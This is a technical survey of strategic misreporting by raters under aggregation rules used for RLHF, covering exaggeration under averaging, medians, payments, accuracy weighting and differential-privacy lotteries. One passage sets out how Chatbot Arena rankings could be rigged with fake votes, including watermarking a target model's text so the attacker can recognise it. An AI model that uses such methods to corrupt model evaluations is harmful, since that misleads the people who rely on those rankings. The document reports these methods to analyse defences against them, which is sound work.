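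Suppose seven of ten raters want a result of 0.2 and three want 1. If everyone reports honestly, the average is 0.44, which is too high for the seven. They lower their reports to 0, the three keep reporting 1, and the average falls to 0.30. The seven would still like a lower number but cannot report less than 0. The phantom rule also gives 0.30, the median of the ten honest reports and nine phantoms.

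| Rule | Outcome | Squared cost ÷ minimum | Total distance ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, honest reports | 0.44 | 1 | 1.40 |
| Average, equilibrium | 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| Median, honest reports | 0.20 | 1.43 | 1 |

The proof is short when the phantom rule's outcome is one of its phantoms, k/n. At least k raters then have ideals at or above k/n. If the equilibrium average were lower than k/n, all of them would want to raise it, so each must already be reporting 1. But k reports of 1 make the average at least k/n, which contradicts the assumption. A symmetric argument rules out a higher average, and a small change to the proof covers outcomes between two phantoms.

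For squared error, the manipulated average's ratio of 1.15 in the table beats the truthful median's 1.43, but it only matches the phantom rule, which gives 0.30 without requiring anyone to strategise. The average achieves a ratio of 1 only if raters are honest, so when they know how to exaggerate, squared error is 15% above the minimum under either rule. If the objective is total distance, exaggeration improves the average's ratio from 1.40 to 1.17, because it moves the outcome towards the median.

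Exaggeration can also make the result much worse. If 99 raters have an ideal of 0 and one has an ideal of 0.01, the honest average is 0.0001, and its total distance from the ideals is 1.98 times the minimum. By reporting 1, the lone rater moves the average to 0.01, her ideal. The total distance is then 99 times the minimum, even though the outcome is within 0.01 of everyone's ideal. Aziz and colleagues therefore prefer to measure each rater's welfare as 1 minus her distance. On that measure, both the equilibrium and the honest average are guaranteed to keep at least 83% of the best possible welfare.

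These results assume that everybody manipulates equally well. Suppose half of the raters are at 0.4 and half at 0.6. The average is 0.5 whether all of them are honest or all exaggerate. If only those at 0.6 manipulate, they report 0.8 and move the average to 0.6. The squared cost doubles, and the honest half bears all of it. With an even number of raters, the phantom rule would have picked 0.5 no matter which raters were strategic. A truthful rule therefore protects people who do not strategise, a benefit that a comparison of equilibria leaves out.

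The equilibrium also assumes that raters know one another's preferences, though a rater far from the average only needs to guess on which side of her ideal the average will fall. According to Aziz and colleagues, Renault and Trannoy showed in 2007 that large groups without full information approach the same outcome under mild assumptions. The limits on reports matter more, because on an unlimited scale raters who disagree can always exaggerate further, as they could under the midpoint rule.

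Rollmann notes in *Voting over Resource Allocation* that the median, though truthful, has many Nash equilibria besides honesty, some of them bad for everyone, whereas the average has a unique and Pareto-efficient one. If ten raters all have an ideal of 0.2 but report 0.9, the median is 0.9 and no single rater can change it. Honesty never leaves a rater worse off, so nobody has a reason to start reporting 0.9, but the median's guarantee still depends on raters recognising this.

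### Exaggeration in RLHF

Ordinary RLHF behaves much like the average. Wojtowicz and colleagues study it under the usual logistic model, assuming that each rater provides a fixed share of the labels on each query and that the trained model receives the same mix of queries as the raters did. Under these assumptions, the trained model's impact is the average of the impacts that each rater's reported weights would produce alone.

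A rater who multiplies all her weights by a number above 1 therefore always gains, whatever the others do, because her share of the average moves towards her ideal impact. A larger multiple is always better, so there is no best report. The lie is hard to recognise from her labels. If her utilities for two responses differ by 0.5, she picks the one she prefers 62% of the time when she follows the logistic model honestly, and 92% of the time when she multiplies her weights by five.

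If all raters do this, their labels approach certainty and the model approaches a random dictatorship. The gap in impact shrinks exponentially with the multiple, and it shrinks most slowly when raters are nearly indifferent on some queries.

Exaggeration destroys the information that honest labels contain about how strongly raters prefer one response to another. Suppose seven raters prefer response a to b by 0.5 each and three prefer b to a by 2 each. Response b is better in total, by 6 to 3.5. With honest labels, the model picks b 53% of the time, slightly better than a coin toss. With full exaggeration, it picks b only 30% of the time.

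But honest labels also leave the model's choices partly random. If all ten raters prefer option a by 0.5, a model that reproduces their honest labels picks a only 62% of the time and achieves 24% of the possible gain over a coin toss. If the raters exaggerate fully, the model achieves the whole gain. Honest RLHF is therefore a poor stand-in for the optimum, but this is not a reason to welcome exaggeration, because a developer could get the same improvement by making the trained model's choices less random.

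Under the assumptions above, if every rater exaggerated fully, ordinary RLHF would lose 16% to 42% of the possible welfare on the four real datasets, as much as random dictatorship did. A developer who rejects random dictatorship because of that loss can avoid it with ordinary RLHF only while raters don't exaggerate fully, and would otherwise need a different rule.

When raters rank more than two responses, they can also misstate the order of their preferences. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that common training objectives for reward models implicitly use the Borda count. In an example with six raters and three responses, three raters prefer the order a, b, c and three prefer b, a, c. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, a and b get 9 points each and c gets none. Each camp can lower the score of the other camp's favorite by ranking it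 last, below c. If both camps do this, all three responses get 6 points, and c ties for first although every rater likes it least. If c then wins the tie, every rater is worse off than under truthful rankings, which cannot happen with exaggeration on a line.

### Do people manipulate?

Laboratory experiments suggest that people manipulate a vote when they can see how to do it. Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, ran Borda elections and found surprisingly little manipulation, even among participants who knew they had better information than others about everyone's preferences. The rate rose significantly when participants also learned how the others had voted.

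In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021), participants divided a fixed budget among several projects. Under the average, theory predicts extreme votes, and participants cast them in situations where the equilibrium strategy was easy to identify. Under a median rule adjusted to fit the budget, theory predicts that people will often vote honestly, but the results were mixed. Whether a rule can be manipulated therefore does not fully determine whether people vote honestly.

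*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites findings that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, misreport their demographics, experience or devices to qualify for better-paid work. It also cites weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain to gain influence over a combined forecast. These examples mainly concern money and status, and neither involves raters with a stake in how a trained model behaves.

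The motive for manipulation is clearer on public leaderboards, where a developer benefits when its model ranks higher. On Chatbot Arena, users compare responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that about a thousand votes could raise a chosen model's rank or lower its competitors' ranks, based on an offline simulation without bot protection.

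*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) finds a more efficient method, in which the attacker also rigs comparisons that don't include the target model. Every vote changes the ratings of the models involved, and so can change the target's rank. This could raise the target's position with only hundreds of new votes. An attacker who votes only when the target appears must recognise it, for example from a hidden watermark in its text, and skip about 99% of comparisons, because the site hosts more than 190 models. The experiments used about 1.7 million historical votes.

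Both studies demonstrate a weakness but do not report that anyone exploited it. A strategyproof rule would not fix this weakness, because it removes the gain from one dishonest report but not the gain from many fake accounts. Under random dictatorship, someone who controls a tenth of the accounts decides the outcome a tenth of the time. The defences worked out with Chatbot Arena's developers, which include logins and tests to exclude bots, aim to limit how many votes a person can cast.

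Odd labels in RLHF data have a plausible explanation other than strategic rating. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often have no settled opinion and form one on the spot from the question's wording or context. In two datasets, they found that inconsistent answers were systematically skewed. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harmfulness judgement on 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Systematic bias in labels is therefore not in itself evidence of strategy, and a truthful rule cannot recover preferences that raters do not have.

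Strategic labelling to steer a model has so far been predicted more than documented. The experiments suggest it is most likely when raters care about the result, understand the rule and can see what others have reported. A developer could reduce it by keeping individual labels and running totals private, but outsiders would then find the process harder to check.

### Paying raters

Payments could remove the incentive to lie without giving up the best outcome. Because raters may have to pay for claiming a strong preference, the rule can take such claims into account. Hao and Duan report that Sun and co-authors design payments for fine-tuning a language model with several participants' reward models. In the example with 101 raters, the lone rater's lie would gain her 0.1 but incur a VCG charge of 99.0, so she would do better to be honest, and the method would pick response a.

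VCG assumes a common scale for preferences and money, so a wealthy rater, who gives up money more easily, has more influence. Honest raters may also have to pay whenever their reports change the outcome, which a contractor earning a small wage for a batch of labels is unlikely to accept. Hao and Duan add that most payment schemes cover a single round, whereas developers collect feedback repeatedly and raters can plan ahead.

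### Weighting raters by past accuracy

Hao and Duan reward raters with influence instead of money. In each round a rater reports the probability that one of two responses is correct, for example that a road is congested. The platform averages the reports using the raters' current weights, trains the model on the result and later checks the facts. It then multiplies each rater's weight by

$$1-\alpha\,(\text{report}-\text{outcome})^2 ,$$

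where the outcome is 1 or 0 and α is a small positive number. If a round has several questions, the squared errors are averaged.

The scheme is truthful because of the form of its penalty. Suppose a rater thinks the probability is 0.6. Her expected squared error is 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and rises to 0.28 if she reports 0.8. A cruder rule might give a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the outcome, 1/2 for one within 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Reporting 0.8 instead of 0.6 would then double her expected weight from 0.3 to 0.6. Even a standard learning rule that shrinks weights exponentially with squared error gives some confident raters a reason to exaggerate.

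Over T rounds, the total squared error exceeds that of the most accurate single rater by at most $3\sqrt{(T\ln n)/2}$. With 50 raters and 10,000 rounds, the excess is at most 0.042 per round, and this bound shrinks as the number of rounds grows. The median of the reports has no such guarantee, because it always gives careless and accurate raters the same weight.

The method is limited to questions of fact because the platform must be able to check the correct answer later, as it can with road sensors. Contested moral and political questions have no comparable check. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) discusses peer prediction for cases without a known answer. Peer prediction bases a rater's reward on how her reports relate to those of other raters. However, Hao and Duan show that one common way of comparing reports, which infers both the right answers and the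 raters' reliability from the reports themselves, rewards raters for siding with the majority. On a question of values, this would penalise raters who honestly report a minority view.

The other assumption is that raters want weight for its own sake, or for the pay attached to it. Kleine Buening and colleagues object to this assumption in an earlier version of the method, because people with a stake in the model care about what it does. Such a rater could answer factual questions honestly for months and then use her accumulated weight to back one lie that matters to her. When the weights work as intended, they shift influence towards the single most accurate rater, which is sensible for predicting traffic but would amount to a dictatorship on a question of values.

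## Does settling for approximate truthfulness narrow the gap?

Under an ε-strategyproof mechanism, a rater can gain at most ε by misreporting. Whether ε is small depends on the scale of the raters' losses, so suppose the outcome is a number between 0 and 1 and each rater's loss is the distance between the outcome and her preferred value.

The average of n reports is approximately truthful with ε = 1/n, because one rater can change her report by at most 1, which moves the average by at most 1/n. If everyone is honest, the average minimizes the sum of squared distances. An exactly truthful rule can double that sum, and even the best truthful lottery can raise it by half. With 1,000 raters, accepting that a rater could gain up to 0.001 by lying avoids this loss.

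The same approach doesn't work for the maximum cost. The midpoint of the two extreme reports minimizes that cost, but a single rater can move the midpoint far. If she is at 1/2 and everyone else is at 0, she can move the midpoint from 1/4 to her ideal of 1/2 by reporting 1. She gains 1/4 no matter how many raters there are.

Even for the average, the guarantee depends on raters passing up small gains. Adding raters reduces what each can gain by exaggerating, but not the combined effect. In the earlier example with seven raters at 0.2 and three at 1, exaggeration lowered the average from 0.44 to 0.30. With 700 and 300 raters, one rater at 0.2 who reports 0 lowers it by 0.0002, but if all 700 do so, it still falls to 0.30.

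### Limiting the influence of each report

McSherry and Talwar's *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* gives a general way to limit each rater's influence, using differential privacy, a standard for releasing statistics without revealing much about any individual. A lottery meets this standard with parameter η if changing one person's report changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\eta}$, which is about 1 + η when η is small. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, lying can then raise a rater's expected utility by at most $e^{\eta}-1$.

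Their exponential mechanism has this property. Let F(y) be the average utility that raters report for option y. The mechanism picks y with probability proportional to

$$e^{\,n\eta F(y)/2}.$$

Changing one report changes F(y) by at most 1/n, so each option's weight and the sum of all the weights each change by a factor of at most $e^{\eta/2}$. Each option's probability therefore changes by a factor of at most $e^{\eta}$. Better options are exponentially more likely, and with m options the expected average utility is at most 2 ln m/(nη) below the best possible.

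Suppose raters score three options, giving their favourite 1 and their least preferred 0, and η is 0.05. Under the approximately truthful rule, no rater can gain more than 0.051 by lying. The best option has an average utility of at least 1/3, so if everyone reports honestly, the rule achieves at least 89% of the highest possible welfare with 1,200 raters and at least 98.9% with 12,000. No exactly truthful rule can guarantee more than 94%, and the best known guarantees 66%.

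Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, object that such a lottery makes every report nearly optimal, not just the honest one. Lying can even be a rater's best strategy whatever the others do. In their example, a seller uses the exponential mechanism to choose between charging 0.5 and 1 for a digital product, favoring the price that would bring in more revenue. Every buyer values the product at slightly more than 1, but claiming a lower value always makes the lower price a little more likely. If all the buyers do this, the seller probably charges 0.5 and earns half of what was possible.

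### Punishing lies

Nissim and colleagues restore exact truthfulness by running a different rule with a small probability q. Under this rule, a liar loses more than she could gain from the private lottery.

Suppose a city opens several clinics on a line from 0 to 1, and clinics and raters can be only at multiples of 1/g. The punishing rule picks two neighbouring points at random, regardless of the reports. It puts one clinic at the left point and all the others at the right point, and each rater must use the clinic nearest to her reported location. If she reports a false location, there is a chance of at least 1/g that both points lie in the interval between her reported and true locations, endpoints included. She must then use the wrong clinic, which is 1/g further away. Lying therefore adds at least q/g² to her expected distance through the punishing rule. She can gain at most 2η by lying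 in the private lottery, so honesty is best if q is at least 2ηg².

A small η makes the private lottery less accurate, while a large one requires the city to use the punishing rule more often. With K clinics and a suitable balance between the two, the expected average distance exceeds the optimum by at most

$$\frac{6g}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\ln\frac{n(g+1)^K}{2g^2}} .$$

For two clinics and g = 10, this bound is 0.22 with a million raters and 0.025 with 100 million. Clinics fixed at 0.2 and 0.7 would already be within 0.3 of everyone, so the guarantee is useful only for very large populations, although the constants in the proof are loose. If raters can be anywhere on the line, the bound is of order $\ln n/n^{1/3}$, and for two clinics it exceeds 1, the length of the line, even with a billion raters.

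These additive bounds are compatible with the large approximation ratios for two facilities. If nearly all raters are located at one of two points, the optimal average distance is close to zero, so a small additive error can be many times the optimum.

The punishment also works only if the designer can restrict people's choices. A city can assign residents to clinics, but it has nothing to assign if everyone shares a single outcome. The designer could punish with random dictatorship instead, but that rule picks a given liar with probability only 1/n. Feldman and Wilf's lottery for squared distance uses random dictatorship this way, which is why its ratio of 3/2 does not improve with more raters.

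### Approximately truthful voting

Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, adapt the idea to rankings. They start from any deterministic voting rule, such as plurality, which elects the option with the most first places. For each option, let D be the smallest number of ballots that would have to change for it to win. Their lottery picks the option with probability proportional to 1 − ξD, or never if this is negative, where

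$$\xi=\frac{\varepsilon}{m(m+1+\varepsilon)} .$$

One ballot changes each D by at most 1, so it barely changes the probabilities, and no voter can gain more than ε.

With 100 million voters, three options and ε = 0.001, the lottery always picks an option that could have won if 12,500 or fewer voters had changed their ballots. It is therefore certain to pick the plurality winner if that option leads by more than 25,000 votes. If the lead is 10,000 and the third option is far behind, the lottery picks the runner-up about 37% of the time.

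This uncertainty is unavoidable in close elections. If the original rule is not a dictatorship and can elect three or more options, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that in some situation a voter can lie to change the winner from b to a, which she prefers. A lottery that matched the rule's winner at least 70% of the time would pick b at least that often if she were honest, and a at least that often if she lied. If she values a and everything she ranks above it at 1, and everything else at 0, lying would raise her expected value by at least 0.4.

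With n voters and m candidates, Birrell and Pass can approximate any voting rule for large electorates if ε, the most a voter can gain by lying, is well above 1/n. They also state that when ε is below 1/(nm³), a rule must be a mixture of rules that depend on one voter and rules with at most two possible winners. This second claim is too strong, because a rule that uses random dictatorship with probability 1 − ε and plurality otherwise is a counterexample. Lying can help a voter only when plurality is used, so no voter gains more than ε, however small ε is. The rule also always elects a unanimous favourite, which a mixture of the stated kind can do only if it is a mixture of dictatorships, and this rule is not.

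A threshold near 1/n does exist for rules that always stay close to the plurality winner. Suppose the voters are divided into a fixed number of equal blocs, each with identical preferences. If the members of one bloc switch to a false ballot one at a time, each switch raises a member's expected utility by at most ε, so all the switches together raise it by less than nε. When ε is far below 1/n, a bloc can therefore gain almost nothing by lying. By Gibbard's theorem, a rule under which blocs gain nothing by lying, and which always respects unanimity, must be a random dictatorship among the blocs. A random dictatorship would sometimes elect an option that only one bloc supports, which may be far from winning under plurality.

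By the same reasoning, coalitions weaken the guarantee. If t voters coordinate, each can gain up to tε, or 0.1 for a group of 100 when ε is 0.001. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a guarantee for language models that limits a group's incentive to manipulate to a constant plus a multiple of the group's true share of the population.

### Choosing the nearest candidate

*Approximately Strategy-proof Mechanisms for (Constrained) Facility Location* (Sui and Boutilier, 2015) considers raters who can be anywhere in space but must choose from a fixed list of candidates. One of its mechanisms takes the coordinate-wise median and picks the candidate nearest to it. This is truthful on a line, even for coalitions, but not in the plane.

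Suppose the candidates are at (1, 0) and (0, 3), and three raters are at (1, 3), (0, 1.4) and (2, 0). The coordinate-wise median is (1, 1.4), and the candidate nearest the median wins. That is the candidate at (1, 0), who is 3 away from the first rater. If she instead reports (0, 3), the median moves to (0, 1.4) and the candidate at (0, 3) wins, who is 1 away from her. Sui and Boutilier show that such gains are at most the distance between the two candidates, and they prove a smaller bound for some layouts. The simpler bound is weak because replacing one candidate with another never helps anyone by more than the distance between the two.

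Their data suggest typical gains are much smaller. They used 3,800 complete ballots from the Dublin West constituency in Ireland's 2002 election to estimate voters' positions in a plane. They applied the coordinate-wise median without restricting the outcome to candidates, so only coalitions could gain. As they added honest voters, the share of samples in which some pair could manipulate rose from 9.7% to 100%, but the average gain for the most successful pair fell from 6.2% of its cost to 0.33%.

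Gains were larger when the facility sites came from a list of 88 American cities. With two manipulators and two honest raters, the average gain was 52%, though it also fell quickly as honest raters joined. All these figures probably overstate what real voters could achieve, because they assume that the manipulators can find each other and know everyone else's report.

### The median algorithm for human feedback

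Kleine Buening and colleagues use approximate truthfulness to avoid the 1/n limit on welfare under exactly truthful RLHF. As before, a rater's reward is a weighted sum of d features, and she labels s comparisons. Their algorithm is Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates).

1. For each rater, find the feature weights that make her answers most probable.
2. Build a confidence set around this estimate, containing every weight vector that is reasonably consistent with her answers. Its radius shrinks in proportion to √(d/s).
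3. Choose one vector from each rater's set and take their coordinate-wise median. Repeat this for every possible choice to get the set of possible medians.
4. For each policy, find the lowest reward that any possible median gives it. Choose the policy for which this lowest reward is highest.

The incentive guarantee relies on the strong assumption that the average feature values the model can achieve form a hyperrectangle, or box. This means the model can set each feature anywhere between its minimum and maximum, whatever it does with the others. Suppose every feature can range from −1 to 1 and the algorithm knows the reported weights exactly. The chosen policy then sets a feature to 1 if its median weight is positive and to −1 if it is negative. With an odd number of raters and no zero weights, this is a majority vote on each feature. Honest reporting is optimal because exaggerating a weight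 does not change a rater's vote, and reversing its sign can only help the side she opposes.

Without the box, the median is open to manipulation even when the weights are known. Suppose the model can give only response a, with features (1/2, 1/2), or response b, with features (3/4, 0). Three raters have the weights (3, 1), (0, 3) and (6, 2). The median is (3, 2), which scores a at 2.5 and b at 2.25, so the algorithm picks a. If the first rater reports (6, 1) instead, the median becomes (6, 2), which scores a at 4 and b at 4.5. The algorithm then picks b, and her true reward rises from 2 to 2.25. Such conflicts between features are likely in practice, since a response can't be both very short and very detailed.

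Estimation error creates an incentive to lie even with the box. Suppose a rater slightly favours a feature, but her answers leave its sign uncertain. If her view is decisive, the cautious policy may set the feature to 0 instead of 1. She could prevent this by answering as though she cared much more about it. But the algorithm is unlikely to miss the sign of a weight that is much larger than the estimation error, so she can do this only with features that matter little to her. Kleine Buening and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, rater i gains no more than

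$$\text{constant}\cdot\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(n/\delta)}{s}} .$$

The factor $\kappa_i$ measures how well a rater's comparisons cover the features that a policy could change. Suppose there are two features, each ranging from −1 to 1. If the two responses in each comparison differ by 1 in both features, and the differences are uncorrelated, $\kappa_i$ is √2, about 1.4. If they differ by only 0.1 in the second feature, $\kappa_i$ is about 10, and she must label about 50 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. If a feature never varies, its weight cannot be estimated from her answers and there is no guarantee. Ordinary performance guarantees need good coverage only of the best policy, but a lie could lead to any policy, so this bound needs good coverage of all of them. She cannot change $\kappa_i$, because it depends on which comparisons she sees, not on how she answers them.

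Each rater would have to supply a lot of data. With the 15 features used for Community Alignment, √(d/s) is 0.87 for a rater who made 20 comparisons, and reducing it to 0.1 would take 1,500. The constant also grows exponentially with the largest possible reward, because the strength of a preference is hard to estimate from nearly certain answers.

The proof also has a gap. It treats each feature separately, but the confidence sets are ellipsoids, in which errors in different features can be linked. Suppose the algorithm knows that one rater has the weights (0.01, 5) and another has (−10, −10). A third rater's confidence set is a narrow ellipse around the line from (3, −1) to (−1, 3). If the first rater is honest, every policy that moves either feature away from 0 has a negative worst case, so the algorithm leaves both at 0 and her reward is 0. If she reports (5, 5), the possible medians lie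 close to the third rater's line, where the two weights add up to 2. The algorithm can then safely set both features to 1, and her true reward rises to 5.01, even though the algorithm knew her weights exactly. A separate confidence interval for each feature would prevent this, and the argument about weak preferences would then hold.

### Is a small gain harmless?

Limiting how much a liar can gain does not limit the harm to everyone else. In the earlier example with 101 raters, one rater gained only 0.1 by manipulating Pessimistic Social Welfare, but total reward fell from 99.0 to 0.1. Differential privacy gives better protection because one report can hardly change the outcome, though it cannot prevent many small lies from adding up.

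Birrell and Pass reply that people often ignore small gains. Lying may be unpleasant, working out the best lie takes effort, and a cautious voter who doesn't know how others will vote may not risk it. Sui and Boutilier similarly call a mechanism "practically strategy-proof" if the gain from the best lie isn't worth the effort of finding it.

How much effort a lie takes depends on the rule. According to *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014), research on voting has found that opportunities to manipulate are fairly common, and that a voter who knows everyone else's preferences can compute a successful lie efficiently. Under the plain average, she only needs to know whether the result is likely to be above or below her ideal. Once someone has explained the strategy, others can copy it with almost no effort.

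A rater who can gain almost nothing by lying may also lose almost nothing by clicking at random. The approximate guarantee is therefore most credible when honesty takes the least effort. For example, marking the preferred response is easier than faking a particular strength of preference over many comparisons.

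## Does a larger pool of raters narrow the gap?

Adding raters does not improve the best approximation ratio a truthful rule can guarantee. It reduces what any one rater can gain by lying, which makes approximately truthful rules easier to defend. Whether it also brings the outcome closer to the optimum depends on the population. If a minority cares much more than the majority, for example, a larger pool can make the wrong decision more likely.

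### Worst cases at every size

No truthful rule for 3,000 raters has a better ratio than every truthful rule for three. If one did, a designer with three raters could copy each report 1,000 times and apply the larger rule to the copies. A rater who lies would then change 1,000 reports, which is equivalent to changing them one at a time. Each change is a lie by a single participant with her preferences, and the larger rule is truthful whatever the others report, so no change can improve the outcome for her and the copying rule is truthful. Copying everyone equally often also leaves the ratio unchanged, so the copying rule would be a truthful rule for three raters with a better ratio than any such rule, which is a contradiction. The argument also works for lotteries, and for costs as well as welfare.

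The bounds of 2 and 3/2 for maximum cost on a line show the same thing, because only two raters matter in those proofs and any number of others can be at the midpoint between them.

Some guarantees get worse as the pool grows. Random dictatorship's ratio for social cost rises towards 2, or towards 3 when raters rank options in an unknown space. For two facilities, the best deterministic ratio is n − 2. The ceiling of 1/n for truthful RLHF falls as raters are added, until they outnumber the options. The proof by Wojtowicz and colleagues that random dictatorship can lose almost everything holds for any pool of two or more raters. With n raters of equal weight, the proof requires one rater to care n − 1 times as much as each of the others about the question that divides them.

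Such populations may be rare. If the positions of 1,000 raters are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the median is close to 1/2, and its maximum cost is on average about 2.5% above the minimum possible. But if the raters cover the whole interval and half of them are below 0.2, the median's ratio is about 1.6, and adding more raters from the same population does not reduce it.

### One rater among many

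In *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (2019), Azevedo and Budish proposed a weaker form of truthfulness for large groups. They assume that a participant doesn't know the others' reports and treats them as independent draws from a distribution that gives every possible report a positive probability. A mechanism is strategyproof in the large if, for every such distribution, the most a participant can expect to gain by lying shrinks to zero as the group grows.

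The midpoint rule shows how much weaker this is. Under it, a rater can gain 1/4 by lying in some situations, however large the group is. Suppose reports must lie between 0 and 1, and each of 1,000 other raters has a 1% chance of reporting 0 and a 1% chance of reporting 1. The chance that either end has no report is below 0.01%. When both ends have reports, no lie can move the midpoint, so the rater's expected gain from lying is below 0.00005. The rule passes the test, but only because the outcome is almost always 1/2, regardless of what most raters want.

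Harvard's course draft fails the test. A student's report largely determines her own courses, so ranking popular courses too high still helps her even when many more students take part. When everyone shares one outcome, such as a tax rate or the behaviour of a single model, each report has less influence as the pool grows. Most familiar voting rules then pass, so the test does little to help a designer choose among them.

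Azevedo and Budish also prove that, under a continuity condition, a designer can replace a manipulable mechanism with one that is strategyproof in the large and has nearly the same outcomes as the original does when people manipulate it. The new mechanism estimates the distribution of preferences from the reports and then plays each participant's equilibrium strategy for them. In the earlier example, with seven in ten raters at 0.2 and three in ten at 1, the replacement would pick about 0.30, as the original does under manipulation, rather than the honest average of 0.44.

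### The geometric median

In the plane, raters can manipulate the geometric median, which is the point of least total distance from their reports. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi et al., 2023) studies how much they can gain by doing so.

The geometric median is the point where the pulls of all the reports balance, and each report pulls with the same strength regardless of its distance from the outcome. A rater who lies can therefore change the direction of her pull but not its strength. If the outcome moves equally easily in every direction, she does best by reporting honestly, which pulls it straight towards her ideal. But if it moves more easily in one direction, she can gain by shifting her pull towards that direction.

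Suppose 1,000 other raters are distributed as follows:

- 450 at (1, 0) and 450 at (−1, 0);
- 50 at (0, 1) and 50 at (0, −1).

The geometric median is (0, 0). One more rater can move it by 0.01 along the first axis but only by about 0.001 along the second. Moving left or right brings the outcome closer to 450 raters and equally farther from another 450, so only the other 100 limit the movement. If the new rater's ideal is (3, 3), an honest report brings the outcome 0.0056 closer to her. Reporting (9, 1) brings it 0.0071 closer, so she gains about 0.0015 by lying. With ten times as many raters, the gain would be a tenth as large.

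El-Mhamdi and co-authors measure the gain as a ratio. In a large population, an honest rater's distance from the outcome is at most 1 + α times the distance she could achieve by lying. Let Λ be the resistance in the stiffest direction divided by the resistance in the softest. Then

$$1+\alpha=\frac{1+\Lambda}{2\sqrt{\Lambda}} .$$

In the example, Λ is 9, so 1 + α is 1.67. If the population resists equally in every direction, α is 0. The paper calls uneven resistance "skewness", although the population in the example is symmetric about its centre.

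For a fixed number of raters, no finite α covers every arrangement. In a large population, α settles at a constant. This is consistent with the falling gains in the example, because the largest ratios occur for raters whose ideals are already extremely close to the outcome, and reducing a tiny distance by 40% gains them almost nothing. For everyone else, the possible gain is a small part of a much larger distance.

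The incentive guarantee for the median algorithm of Kleine Buening and colleagues doesn't improve with more raters either, and contains a term that grows slowly with n. The guarantee has to hold for every possible set of reports by the other raters, including those where one rater decides the sign of a median, which is unlikely in a large random sample.

### Coalitions and fake accounts

Neither result protects against people who act together. Azevedo and Budish assume that the other reports are independent, and El-Mhamdi and co-authors consider a single liar. In the geometric-median example, one additional account can move the outcome by 0.01, but someone who uses 50 accounts to report a point far to the right can move it by 0.58. If the honest pool and the number of fake accounts both grow tenfold, the outcome still moves by 0.58.

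A coalition with a fixed share of the ballots can even become more powerful as the electorate grows. Suppose that in a plurality election, candidates a and b each have a 45% chance of receiving any given vote. The remaining voters support c, and a wins ties. A supporter of c who prefers b to a may vote for b instead.

| Voters | Chance that one such switch changes the winner | Chance that a bloc of 2% changes the winner |
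|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04% | 50% |

The typical margin between a and b grows only with the square root of the number of voters, while the bloc grows in proportion to the number of voters. With a million voters, the bloc can reverse nearly every result in which a would have won.

A larger pool therefore dilutes manipulators only if their number grows more slowly than the pool. A developer who invites randomly chosen people has some control over this, but on an open website, manipulators' accounts may multiply as quickly as honest users.

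### Estimating the average opinion

A truthful rule may not approach the best outcome as the sample grows. *Truthful Univariate Estimators* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2016) studies this for a single number. In the paper's example, a building's managers survey some of the occupants and want to set the temperature to the average of all the occupants' ideal temperatures. Each respondent wants the result to be close to her own ideal.

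The median and mean of a symmetric population are equal, so the median report can be a good estimate of the mean. For a large sample from a normal distribution, the median's mean squared error is about π/2 times that of the sample mean, so the median of 1,000 reports is about as accurate as the mean of 637. When the number of respondents is even, a truthful rule can do slightly better by adding one phantom to the reports before taking the median. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that this is never worse for a symmetric population, wherever the phantom is, though the benefit is limited in large samples.

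For asymmetric populations, the median's error may persist however large the sample is. Suppose slightly more than half of the population has an ideal of 0 and the rest has an ideal of 1. The mean is close to 1/2, but the median of a large sample is 0, so its squared error is close to 1/4. The sample mean's expected squared error is at most 1/(4n), or 0.00025 with 1,000 honest respondents.

Caragiannis and colleagues show that, in large samples, the best truthful rules that treat raters alike and stay within the range of the reports reduce the worst-case squared error from 1/4 to 1/16. Moulin's rule with evenly spaced phantoms achieves this. If it picks y in a large sample, a share y of the raters are at or above y and the rest are at or below it. The mean therefore lies between y² and 2y − y², which puts it at most y(1 − y) from the outcome. That distance is at most 1/4, so the squared error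 is at most 1/16.

No other phantom rule can do better. Let c be the outcome when half of the raters report 0 and half report 1. Assume that c is at most 1/2; the other case is symmetric. Now suppose slightly more than half of the raters report c and the rest report 1. The outcome is still c, because no report has crossed from one side of c to the other. The mean is about (1 + c)/2, which is at least about 1/4 from c.

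### The median algorithm's welfare bound

Kleine Buening and colleagues claim a more optimistic result for their median algorithm for RLHF. If everyone is honest, they state that with probability at least 1 − δ the average welfare per rater falls short of the optimum by at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(n/\delta)}{n}}\;+\;C\,n\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(n/\delta)}{s}} .$$

C is a constant and, as before, d is the number of features and s is the number of comparisons per rater. The coverage factor κ* is large if some rater's comparisons provide little information about the features of the best policy. The part that contains n but not s is meant to account for the difference between the raters' median and average weights. The part with s accounts for errors in estimating those weights.

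Adding raters reduces the first part but increases the second, the estimation part. For it to shrink, the number of comparisons per rater must grow faster than n². Ignoring the constant, the logarithm and the coverage factor, each of 100 raters would have to make 15 million comparisons to bring the estimation part down to 0.1 with 15 features. With 1,000 raters, each would have to make 1.5 billion.

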